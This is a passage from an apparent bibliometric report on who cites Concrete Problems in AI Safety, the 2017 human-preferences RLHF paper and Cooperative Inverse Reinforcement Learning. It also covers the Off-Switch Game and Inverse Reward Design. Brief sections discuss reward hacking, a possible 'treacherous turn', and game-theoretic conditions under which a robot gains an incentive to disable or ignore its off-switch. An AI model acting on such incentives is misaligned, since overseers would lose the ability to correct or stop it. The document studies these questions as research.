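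Toner and Acharya gave a simpler explanation: the growth followed the two papers on adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites both, so here the safety agenda drew on existing robustness research. Its five problems concern accidents, not deliberate attacks. It lists what "a malicious adversary" can do to a system separately, among related topics such as privacy and fairness. A researcher with a new way to fool an image classifier might cite the paper in an introduction, but would find little in it to use.

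Adversarial examples appear to dominate partly because of how the search was done. A search that includes "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift" will find more work on the first. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn people away from related problems, but they couldn't tell from their keywords how much work those problems were getting.

Distributional shift is a better place to look for the paper's influence, because Amodei and colleagues asked for something specific. They wanted a model trained on data from one distribution, p₀, to do well most of the time on data from another, p*, and to give a warning when it was doing badly. The warning matters because models are often confident when they are wrong, as some of the authors had seen with speech recognisers on noisy recordings.

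As an experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The paper added that a single method that worked for speech, computer vision and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) would inspire trust. If robustness researchers built on the agenda, they might have taken up this proposal.

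### What three citing papers took from it

A paper can cite *Concrete Problems* for at least three reasons: to show that a problem matters, to place its own work within the list of five problems, or to use a method, such as one of the proposed experiments. A rough way to tell these uses apart is to remove the citation and see what else in the paper would have to change. Three well-known papers on uncertainty serve as examples.

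The earliest appeared in October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier's own output could reveal its mistakes. Most neural network classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns a raw score z for each possible answer into a probability:

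p(answer k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum is over all the answers. Exponentials grow so fast that a small lead in the raw scores can become near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its predictions had an average confidence of 91%. So they used confidence only to rank inputs, not as the probability that an answer was correct. Their detector flags inputs whose largest probability is low.

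The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a normal example above an abnormal one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 95% when a classifier trained on small pictures of objects was given photographs of whole scenes. It scored only 61% when a program trained to label parts of speech in news articles was given blog posts, which are much closer to its training data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel cite *Concrete Problems* twice, both times in their first paragraph. The first citation, given together with Goodfellow's paper on adversarial examples, supports the point that classifiers fail silently. The second supports their statement that estimating when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety". Both citations motivate the work, and the detection method does not depend on *Concrete Problems*.

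But the two papers have more in common than the citations show. Hendrycks and Gimpel illustrate the danger with a medical model that is so confident in a wrong diagnosis that it doesn't flag the case for a doctor, and Amodei and colleagues had used almost the same example. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested one method on images, film reviews classified as positive or negative, and speech with background noise, which is nearly the range of tests that Amodei and colleagues had asked for. They measured detection rather than calibration, and they don't say that they got the design from *Concrete Problems*. These were common tasks in 2016, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, someone who coded only the citation contexts would record two passing citations and miss the resemblance.

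If *Concrete Problems* did prompt this work, its influence extends beyond the papers that cite it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that was still hard to beat. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this isn't an independent judgement. But later researchers who use the baseline have a reason to cite Hendrycks and Gimpel and no particular reason to cite *Concrete Problems*.

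The second paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), came from DeepMind in December 2016. It proposed training several networks, five by default, from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Those predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the average is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, as it should be. Averaging also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% for one network and 18.7% for ten.

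Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* once, in their introduction, for the claim that overconfident mistakes can be "harmful or offensive". *Concrete Problems* uses those exact words near the start of its section on distributional shift, so at least one of the DeepMind authors had probably read that far.

The same paper shows what a method citation looks like. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took a formula from Goodfellow and his co-authors for altering a training example x in the direction that most increases the model's error:

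x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and ε is a small number that limits the change. They trained their networks on the altered examples along with the originals. They cite Goodfellow as the source for a step of their algorithm. The citation of Amodei supports only one sentence in the introduction, and another reference could replace it.

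The third paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), compared the available methods on data that differed more and more from the training data. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that adjusts a model's confidence using ordinary data, worked well on slightly distorted images but much less well as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best as the data changed, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

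This is close to what *Concrete Problems* had called for, although Ovadia and colleagues tested images, text and advertising data and left out speech. They cite it once, for the statement that robustness to shifted data "is necessary for the safe deployment of machine learning". They cite the other two papers for their methods, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score and the DeepMind ensembles are among the techniques they compared. The later uncertainty papers built on the technical work of the earlier ones, and all three cited *Concrete Problems* in their introductions.

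### How much weight the examples can bear

All four citations in these three papers serve as motivation, and none uses the taxonomy or a method. The papers are only illustrations. They are famous, they all deal with uncertainty, and two of them share an author, Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Even a random sample of three would be weak evidence. If only 37% of citing papers used *Concrete Problems* purely as motivation, all three papers in a random sample would do so about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

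Method citations are probably also rare because *Concrete Problems*, like *The Off-Switch Game*, has no code or dataset to reuse, only definitions and ideas for experiments.

A motivation citation might still record a real influence, but its wording doesn't show whether it does. A researcher who reads the paper, decides that silent failure is worth two years of work and then invents a detector will cite it exactly as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. So will a researcher who had already built the detector and needed a reason for it.

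The second explanation seems likelier for the uncertainty papers on the whole. Charles Blundell, who co-wrote the ensembles paper, had already published a method for measuring a network's uncertainty in 2015, and Amodei and colleagues cite it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also wrote that Hendrycks and Gimpel and one other group had independently reached similar conclusions. Since several groups arrived at the problem together, they would probably have worked on it without a safety agenda. *Concrete Problems* gave them a respectable way to explain why the work mattered outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and Gimpel may be an exception, because their experiments fit the proposal so closely.

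### Safe exploration and side effects

Researchers who study safe exploration needed an agenda even less. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and referred readers to existing surveys for details. They thought the field still needed a set of small test environments with many kinds of trap, so that an agent couldn't succeed by learning to avoid just one.

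Amodei helped build something similar in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Ray and Achiam, introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. The paper proposed that the field treat safe exploration as constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a separate measure of harm, called the cost, as well as a reward. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a fixed limit. Safety Gym is narrower than the 2016 suggestion, which asked for abstract catastrophes as well as physical ones, but it gave researchers a shared set of tasks on which to compare algorithms.

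*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite *Concrete Problems*, the Safety Gym paper and a standard 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. Their other references suggest an interest in physical machines. The 2024 paper cites work on robots that learn to walk in the real world, and the 2026 paper cites surveys of robotics and a paper on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. *Concrete Problems* still seems to have readers in engineering almost ten years after it came out.

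Neither of these can be counted under motivation, taxonomy or method, because a reference list doesn't show why a paper was cited. Judging by the other references, *Concrete Problems* was probably cited for why safe exploration matters, since the survey covers the older algorithms and Safety Gym provides a benchmark.

By contrast, there was little earlier work on side effects, so researchers who took up the problem after 2016 had more reason to start from the proposals of Amodei and colleagues. The simplest was to penalise an agent for any change in the world since it started. Amodei and colleagues recognised that the agent would then also try to stop changes it hadn't caused, including those made by other people. A better version compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when a robot is halfway through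 carrying a heavy box.

A paper that defined and tested a penalty like this would be using *Concrete Problems* for its method, or something close to it. A coder looking for citations that go beyond motivation should therefore start with papers on side effects. A random sample dominated by larger topics could easily contain too few of them to judge. The core papers include one example of the problem being used. In one of the AI safety gridworlds, an agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. Leike and his co-authors had very powerful agents in mind, so this is a case of the safety community using its own agenda.

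## Who cites the paper on learning from human preferences?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gave other researchers a complete training method, whereas *Concrete Problems* gave them little they could run. Companies now use a version of that method to train chatbots. People may therefore cite the paper for its method, whatever they think about AI safety.

### How the method works

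Christiano and colleagues needed a reward model because a person couldn't score everything the agent did over hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, with the reward model's predictions as its reward.
2. A person sees pairs of clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The program discards the pairs that the person can't compare.
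3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

The third process calculates the probability that the person prefers the first clip as exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)), where R1 and R2 are the predicted totals for the two clips. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns pairwise choices into scores. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 3 and 2 give 73%, as do totals of 103 and 102. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how likely one is to beat the other.

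Training fits the model by lowering the sum of the penalties for all the comparisons. Each penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which lowers the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip from 73% to about 71%.

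*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude way to choose questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

People also had to keep giving comparisons while the agent learned. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made the rallies extremely long. Christiano and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* when they describe this result, as a source on the odd behaviour that a faulty reward can produce.

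The method needs very little feedback. Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment in the conference paper, and at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference website. The figures are compatible, and the smaller one fits the paper's conclusion that the method cuts the need for human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. In one experiment with the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on 4 million frames and about 1,300 comparisons, or about one for every 3,000 frames. People saw more than one in every 3,000 frames, because each comparison involved two clips.

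On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward in Enduro, where people gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

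### What was new in 2017

Learning from human judgements was an established idea by then. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They say that their algorithm follows Akrour and colleagues and that their way of asking for feedback follows Wilson and colleagues. They also explain how their method differs from another system, TAMER.

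In their 2012 and 2014 work, Akrour and colleagues used small tasks, with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. They also asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, which take much longer to judge than the short clips Christiano and colleagues used. In their preprint, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times as much human time.

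Wilson and colleagues (2012) had already asked for comparisons of short clips. But they assumed the goal was to imitate an unknown target policy, and they generated the answers with a program instead of asking people.

Knox and Stone's TAMER system learned a reward function from real people. Its trainers rated the agent's actions as they watched, whereas Christiano's chose between recorded clips. Researchers had applied TAMER only to tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly than Christiano's.

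Christiano and colleagues wrote that their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Similarly, according to slides from a 2023 robot learning course at the University of Texas at Austin, the paper's algorithmic contribution was "not significant", but it deserves credit for applying deep reinforcement learning to earlier ideas and exposing the community to RLHF.

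Someone who only wanted to credit the idea of learning from comparisons could have cited Akrour or Wilson, so a citation of the paper by Christiano and colleagues is slightly more informative. Someone who cites it probably works with neural networks, or learned about the idea from people who do.

The preprint also has a paragraph describing the method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The conference version omits this paragraph, so a citation index based only on that version would miss a link between two of the core papers.

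### Games and robots, 2017 to 2021

The paper first appeared as mainstream machine learning research. The conference page for Christiano and colleagues lists five keywords: preference learning, game playing, decision and control, reinforcement learning and robotics. Safety is not among them. On the preprint server, Christiano and colleagues listed the paper under machine learning, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. These labels show only where a reader would have come across the paper. A researcher browsing the conference by subject would have found it alongside work on games and robotics.

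Most of the evidence of who took up the paper in those years was written later. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits the paper with popularising the standard RLHF method and with a "key role" in turning the deep reinforcement learning community towards human feedback. The Texas slides show that people teaching robotics thought the paper worth a class, but the slides attribute its importance to the rise of language models. Both sources date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they may overstate the paper's early influence.

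Existing surveys of safety research would miss many of the paper's early users. The safety clusters CSET chose may leave out reward learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concerns about transformative AI. That rule would exclude a roboticist's paper on using human comparisons to teach a robot arm to pour water, however closely it followed the 2017 method.

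Two of the clearest early uses of the 2017 preferences paper are in other core papers that share authors with it. Its three DeepMind authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, co-wrote the 2018 reward modeling agenda. The other three, Christiano, Brown and Amodei, who had worked on it at OpenAI, co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in 2019. These citations show that the original authors pursued the idea, but not that it had reached anyone new.

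### From simulated robots to chatbots

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how the method came to language models. Gehrmann works at Bloomberg and studies how to score the quality of text. In his account, RLHF began in 2017 with games and robotics, Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated reward models in 2018, and the work culminated in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train the InstructGPT language models to follow instructions.

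Gehrmann's account needs two corrections. It omits the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which had already applied the method to language models and had Stiennon as its second author. Christiano and colleagues were also already training what they called a "separate reward model" in 2017, a year before the agenda that Gehrmann credits.

The main steps stayed the same, but people now compared passages of text instead of clips of behaviour, and the training algorithm changed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used one algorithm for Atari and another for the simulated robots, while Stiennon and colleagues popularised a third, proximal policy optimisation, for generating text.

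Another possible route was to train language systems using automatic scores as rewards. By 2016, researchers were already doing this with reinforcement learning for machine translation, and work on image captions and summaries soon followed. Many of the scores counted the words that a system's output shared with a text written by a person, and models learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Researchers then reduced the problem by developing scores that compared meanings.

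Gehrmann complains that the InstructGPT paper cites none of this literature on reinforcement learning for text. If he is right, the work that led from the preferences paper to InstructGPT developed largely without the people who had already been training text generators with rewards. This could also have affected later citations, because a newcomer who followed InstructGPT's references would have been more likely to find Christiano than the earlier work on translation.

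Some later researchers replaced the human judges with AI systems. Others dropped the separate reward model, as in Direct Preference Optimization (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities. Both groups still train on comparisons, so they have a reason to cite the 2017 paper even if they use little of its algorithm.

### How many of the citations came after 2022?

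Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of the paper's citations, so the share that came after 2022 is unknown. The citation indexes include the dates needed to produce one. Gehrmann used Semantic Scholar's public interface to collect about 10,000 citations per year for each of two fields, and a query about one paper would be much smaller.

Whoever runs the count should calculate the share of citations from 2022 onwards and again from 2023 onwards, because ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022, after most papers dated that year had been written. The share also depends on how much the field grew. Suppose that 80% of the citations came from 2022 onwards, but so did 60% of all AI papers published since 2017. Growth in the number of people writing papers would then explain a large part of the 80%, and only the rest would need to be explained by language models.

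Paper Digest, a research service in New York, ranks the preferences paper 15th among NeurIPS 2017 papers as of March 2026, according to its certificate *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026). It builds the ranking automatically from citations in research papers and granted patents. The service's *Most Influential NIPS Papers (2025-09 Version)* covered 15 papers for each year. If the 2026 list has the same length, the preferences paper is last on it.

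Last place on that list is still a high position at a large conference, and 2017 was a strong year, when the conference also published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The rank of 15 doesn't show when the paper reached the list. It could have been there since 2019 or joined after ChatGPT. The ranking also uses patents, which would pick up companies that use the method without publishing research on it, but the rank doesn't separate patents from papers.

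In the same edition, Paper Digest ranks Direct Preference Optimization second among the NeurIPS papers of 2023. Training on preferences had clearly become a major topic by then. This probably brought the 2017 paper many of its 4,803 citations on Semantic Scholar, although we can't tell how many from the two ranks.

### What later authors use it for

A recent author might cite the paper because they use its method, to credit it as the origin of RLHF, or when discussing AI safety. Gehrmann cites it to credit the origin of RLHF. He cites Christiano and colleagues in his opening paragraph, directly after the abbreviation RLHF, and again in his history of reward models. His experiments compare reward models with older ways of scoring text, and none repeats the 2017 training method. Both citations are passing citations under this report's definition, even though his whole subject developed from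 the paper.

Gehrmann also cites *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking. He describes a language model that exploits accidental patterns in the reward model instead of learning what its designers intended. Amodei and colleagues had described much the same problem using the example of a cleaning robot. Gehrmann treats it as a reason to build better reward models, and he thinks researchers could do so by borrowing from the study of evaluation metrics.

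To look at the field more widely, he took up to 300 papers on reward models from each year between 2021 and 2025 and analysed what they cited. Almost 40% of the cited works had "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" in their title or abstract, and he counted these as citations within the field. When he could assign a cited paper's venue to a research area, the venue was usually a machine learning conference, and much less often one on language or computer vision.

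This fits the idea that the preferences paper now has a largely mainstream audience, but the evidence is indirect. Gehrmann measured what reward model researchers cite, not who cites Christiano. His keywords are also broad enough to match any paper on reinforcement learning, even one on Atari that doesn't involve human feedback. Members of the safety community also publish at machine learning conferences, so a paper's venue doesn't show whether they wrote it.

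Teaching material treats the paper as background to a standard technique. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, includes a short history to explain why the method has the parts it does, and notes that some of the founding papers had uses "totally distinct from modern language models". Rifaki, an electrical engineer at Stanford, lists the 2017 paper third in *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, after InstructGPT and Direct Preference Optimization. The list was updated in April 2026. Rifaki describes the topic as training from human preferences instead of hand-designed reward functions.

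A student who learns about the paper this way will probably cite it as the origin of RLHF. But one research paper, a book and a reading list are too few to show how common that kind of citation is.

### Did the safety motive come along?

Safety researchers produced a technique that the rest of the field adopted. This could be seen as safety work reaching the mainstream, or as the field taking up a useful training method without the safety concerns that motivated it.

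Christiano had safety in mind when he worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, January 2023), he defended that work as a contribution to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He had always expected the basic version to run into difficulties and thought it might prove totally unworkable, partly because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action. He also worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well does damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. But many of the proposed solutions involved learning from costly human evaluations, so he considered the basic version worth developing.

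The case for the first reading is stronger if companies adopted RLHF for safety reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as the main way to adjust large language models before release, with the goal of making them safe and aligned with human objectives. It also lists failures of the resulting models, such as revealing private information and inventing facts. "Safe" here covers the everyday behaviour of a product as well as the dangers of more advanced systems.

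Companies also had a commercial reason, though people disagree about how strong it was. Christiano argued in his post that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the commenter guessed had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. If the commenter was right, companies would have wanted the method even if nobody had connected it with safety. If RLHF mattered as little to revenue as Christiano argued, concern about how the models behaved could explain more of its spread. Neither offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

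The second reading fits the later works better. In the Texas slides, Rifaki's list and Gehrmann's history, the paper matters as a step towards a training technique. Christiano himself asked readers to reject any vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress", which is a warning against treating the method's popularity as a success for safety.

The 2017 paper had little to say about safety to begin with, so it would be too strong to say that the safety motive dropped out. The motive appears in two sentences of the introduction and in the conclusion, in a hope that powerful systems will serve complex human values instead of simple goals. It probably mattered most before the paper was widely cited. It helps explain why Christiano kept working on human feedback until 2020, by which time he and his colleagues had moved from simulated robots to text. People who cite the paper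 today don't need to share that motive, because the method is already standard in their field.

Gehrmann also shares some of the original concern, in a narrower form. He worries about reward hacking, and he expects reward models to judge whether a chatbot refuses undesired requests and avoids toxic language. His paper would fall under the first reading if the coder counts these as safety, and under the second if the coder reserves that word for the dangers of very advanced AI.

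## Who cites Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave researchers a game to analyse, but only an approximate algorithm for simple cases. Applying it required solving the game or changing its rules, and both turned out to be hard. Some of the papers that cite it solve the game or change its rules, while others cite it only as a definition of the problem.

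### The game, with paperclips

The two players are a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these elements:

- the possible states of the world
- a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, Θ, from which one goal, θ, is the human's
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both players receive
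- the probabilities of each starting state and goal, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and observe what the other did.

In the paper's example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

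Suppose the robot assumes that she makes whatever she values most. She makes two staples, so the robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. By that estimate 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

If her θ is 0.49, this is a mistake. The 90 staples are worth only 45.9 to her, and she would have preferred 50 of each. She could have prevented it by making one paperclip and one staple, which would have lost her 0.02 and gained her 4.1. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which amounts to teaching even though the rules don't reward it.

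### Why roboticists were likely readers

Many robotics researchers train robots from human demonstrations, so they already had a use for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' warning to expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that teach quickly instead of ways that earn the most reward. In the experiment, a program played the human and steered a simulated robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presented its cooperative game as a framework for designing human-robot interaction, and the work's funders included a Berkeley centre for research on driving as well as the Future of Life Institute.

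The CSET study also points towards robotics, since all three of its reward learning clusters fell within human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya thought this natural because researchers had used reinforcement learning most in robotics. Much of the work seemed to be aimed at goals other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya found reward learning "a more awkward fit" with AI safety than robustness or interpretability. They didn't check which papers in those clusters cite CIRL, so the clusters show only where it had a potential audience.

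### Robots that work with people

Several papers work on the game itself. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) added cognitive science models of how people teach and how learners interpret a teacher. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made it possible to solve the game with much less computation.

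The original solution replaced the two players with a single planner, who at each step has to choose an action for the human for every goal she might have. With five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million. Malik and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. They could also drop the assumption that she is perfectly rational. Three of the six authors, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, had also co-written the CIRL paper, so the original group was continuing its own work.

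*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the planning as still intractable at runtime, even after the exponential improvement. It gives an exact solution for a restricted class of problems, in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single time step.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a study of trust and team performance, cites CIRL in passing. It credits Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors with formally defining value alignment, then explains that, unlike in its own set-up, the human in most earlier work supervised the robot or demonstrated the task. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists CIRL near work on cars that coordinate with people. This suggests that someone in robotics read CIRL, but doesn't show why they cited it.

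### Inverse reinforcement learning and games with several agents

Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning study a problem that CIRL inherits, which is that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) both list CIRL next to *Inverse Reward Design*, among many works on inferring rewards. These are probably background citations, judging by the two papers' subjects and other references.

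*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) may make more use of the paper. It simulates a robot and a pedestrian at a crosswalk and compares its own method with several others. One of these, labelled "CIRL", does worse than the new method on reward, collisions and reaching the destination. If the label refers to an algorithm based on the 2016 game, this is a method citation, with CIRL as a baseline.

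Mainstream readers could also learn about the game from surveys. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the game's rules, the reduction to a single planner and the result about teaching, but does not build on the idea.

Researchers on multi-agent systems have extended the game, a type now commonly called an "assistance game". In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and the assistant interact repeatedly, and each learns a policy without a central planner. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose performance over time approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

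Other papers on multi-agent learning seem to rely less on CIRL. According to its reference list, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) cites CIRL only on page 21, probably in an appendix. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists it among about a dozen works on inferring the rewards of several agents.

### The safety community

Some safety researchers cite CIRL to explain how their own approach differs. Like CIRL, *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a human and an AI system as players in a game, but its AI system doesn't try to learn the human's reward, and its results don't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

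*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley, is the most ambitious attempt to use the game. It builds an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Russell and Dragan are coauthors, and a grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI partly funded the work. But the paper appeared at a general machine learning conference and solves a technical problem, so someone classifying the citations could reasonably put it under two audiences.

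Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that RLHF made popular for text. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put a block were wrong and reduced its reward. Even after adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house. Their own algorithm trains a network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, then uses those predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one. The assistant trained this way built 27% of the house, and the simulated player needed 158 actions instead of 200.

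It also helped real people, who rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. The imitating assistant stood in for the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether one move, such as a step to the left, is better than another. Their results therefore show that solving a large assistance game can be worthwhile, but not that it works better than RLHF.

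### The Off-Switch Game and Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled *The Off-Switch Game* on CIRL, and many papers that cite the game change one of its assumptions. The obvious one to change is that the human chooses well. *The Off-Switch Game* itself gives the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They represent an unreliable human by the probability that she lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U:

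1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. The earlier robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, so acting at once is worth 1 on average. With β = 10, waiting for permission is worth about 2.4, so the robot should still wait. With β = 50, waiting is worth about 0.9, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considered an irrational human. Benavoli and colleagues later recast the problem as one where the human signals her preferences and the robot has to interpret them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) derives the game as a special case of a multi-agent framework.

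*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removed a different assumption by letting each player see only part of the situation. A robot may then have a reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might know that an action is safe when the human, without that information, would sensibly switch the robot off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this version of the game to look for goals that would make an agent accept correction anyway.

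These five papers all modify the cooperative game. Only four of the 183 citations on Longterm Wiki are labeled "influential", so if all five papers are among the 183, at least one lacks the label despite modifying the game.

*Inverse Reward Design* comes closer to a method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in training, and a larger β means a better designer. The robot infers which goals could have led to the written reward, then avoids actions whose value differs between those goals.

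*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) both extend this procedure. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents it more briefly, as one of several ways for people to guide a learning system. People who design reward learning methods seem to use the paper, while *The Off-Switch Game* attracted people who analyse incentives. These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show how large either audience is.

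### A dispute about how LessWrong received CIRL

Citation counts leave out most of what the safety community wrote about CIRL, because much of it appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. About a decade after CIRL came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued on Twitter about how the community had treated the paper.

Hadfield-Menell said that people had fundamentally misread the paper. He had meant CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely, not as a solution to all of them. But people kept coming to his laboratory to convince him that it wasn't a solution, which he already believed. He said this hostility drove academics away. He also thought that researchers in the wider machine learning field could at least understand the paper, but had engaged with it shallowly because it cited Bostrom.

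Habryka replied that the community had given CIRL a lot of attention. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the forum, and said he had spent over 50 hours on the idea himself. He said critics were answering Stuart Russell, who had a much larger audience and presented CIRL as a new framework for building AI. Their main objection was that uncertainty stops protecting people once a system has learned all it can about what they want. Habryka also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his interpretation on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell agreed that he hadn't posted there, but said he had explained it many times in person and that people should judge the paper by its contents.

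The objection about uncertainty is correct, because in *The Off-Switch Game* the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone falls to zero as its uncertainty does. But Hadfield-Menell answered that the paper identifies conditions under which a robot would defer to people, and doesn't claim that those conditions will always hold.

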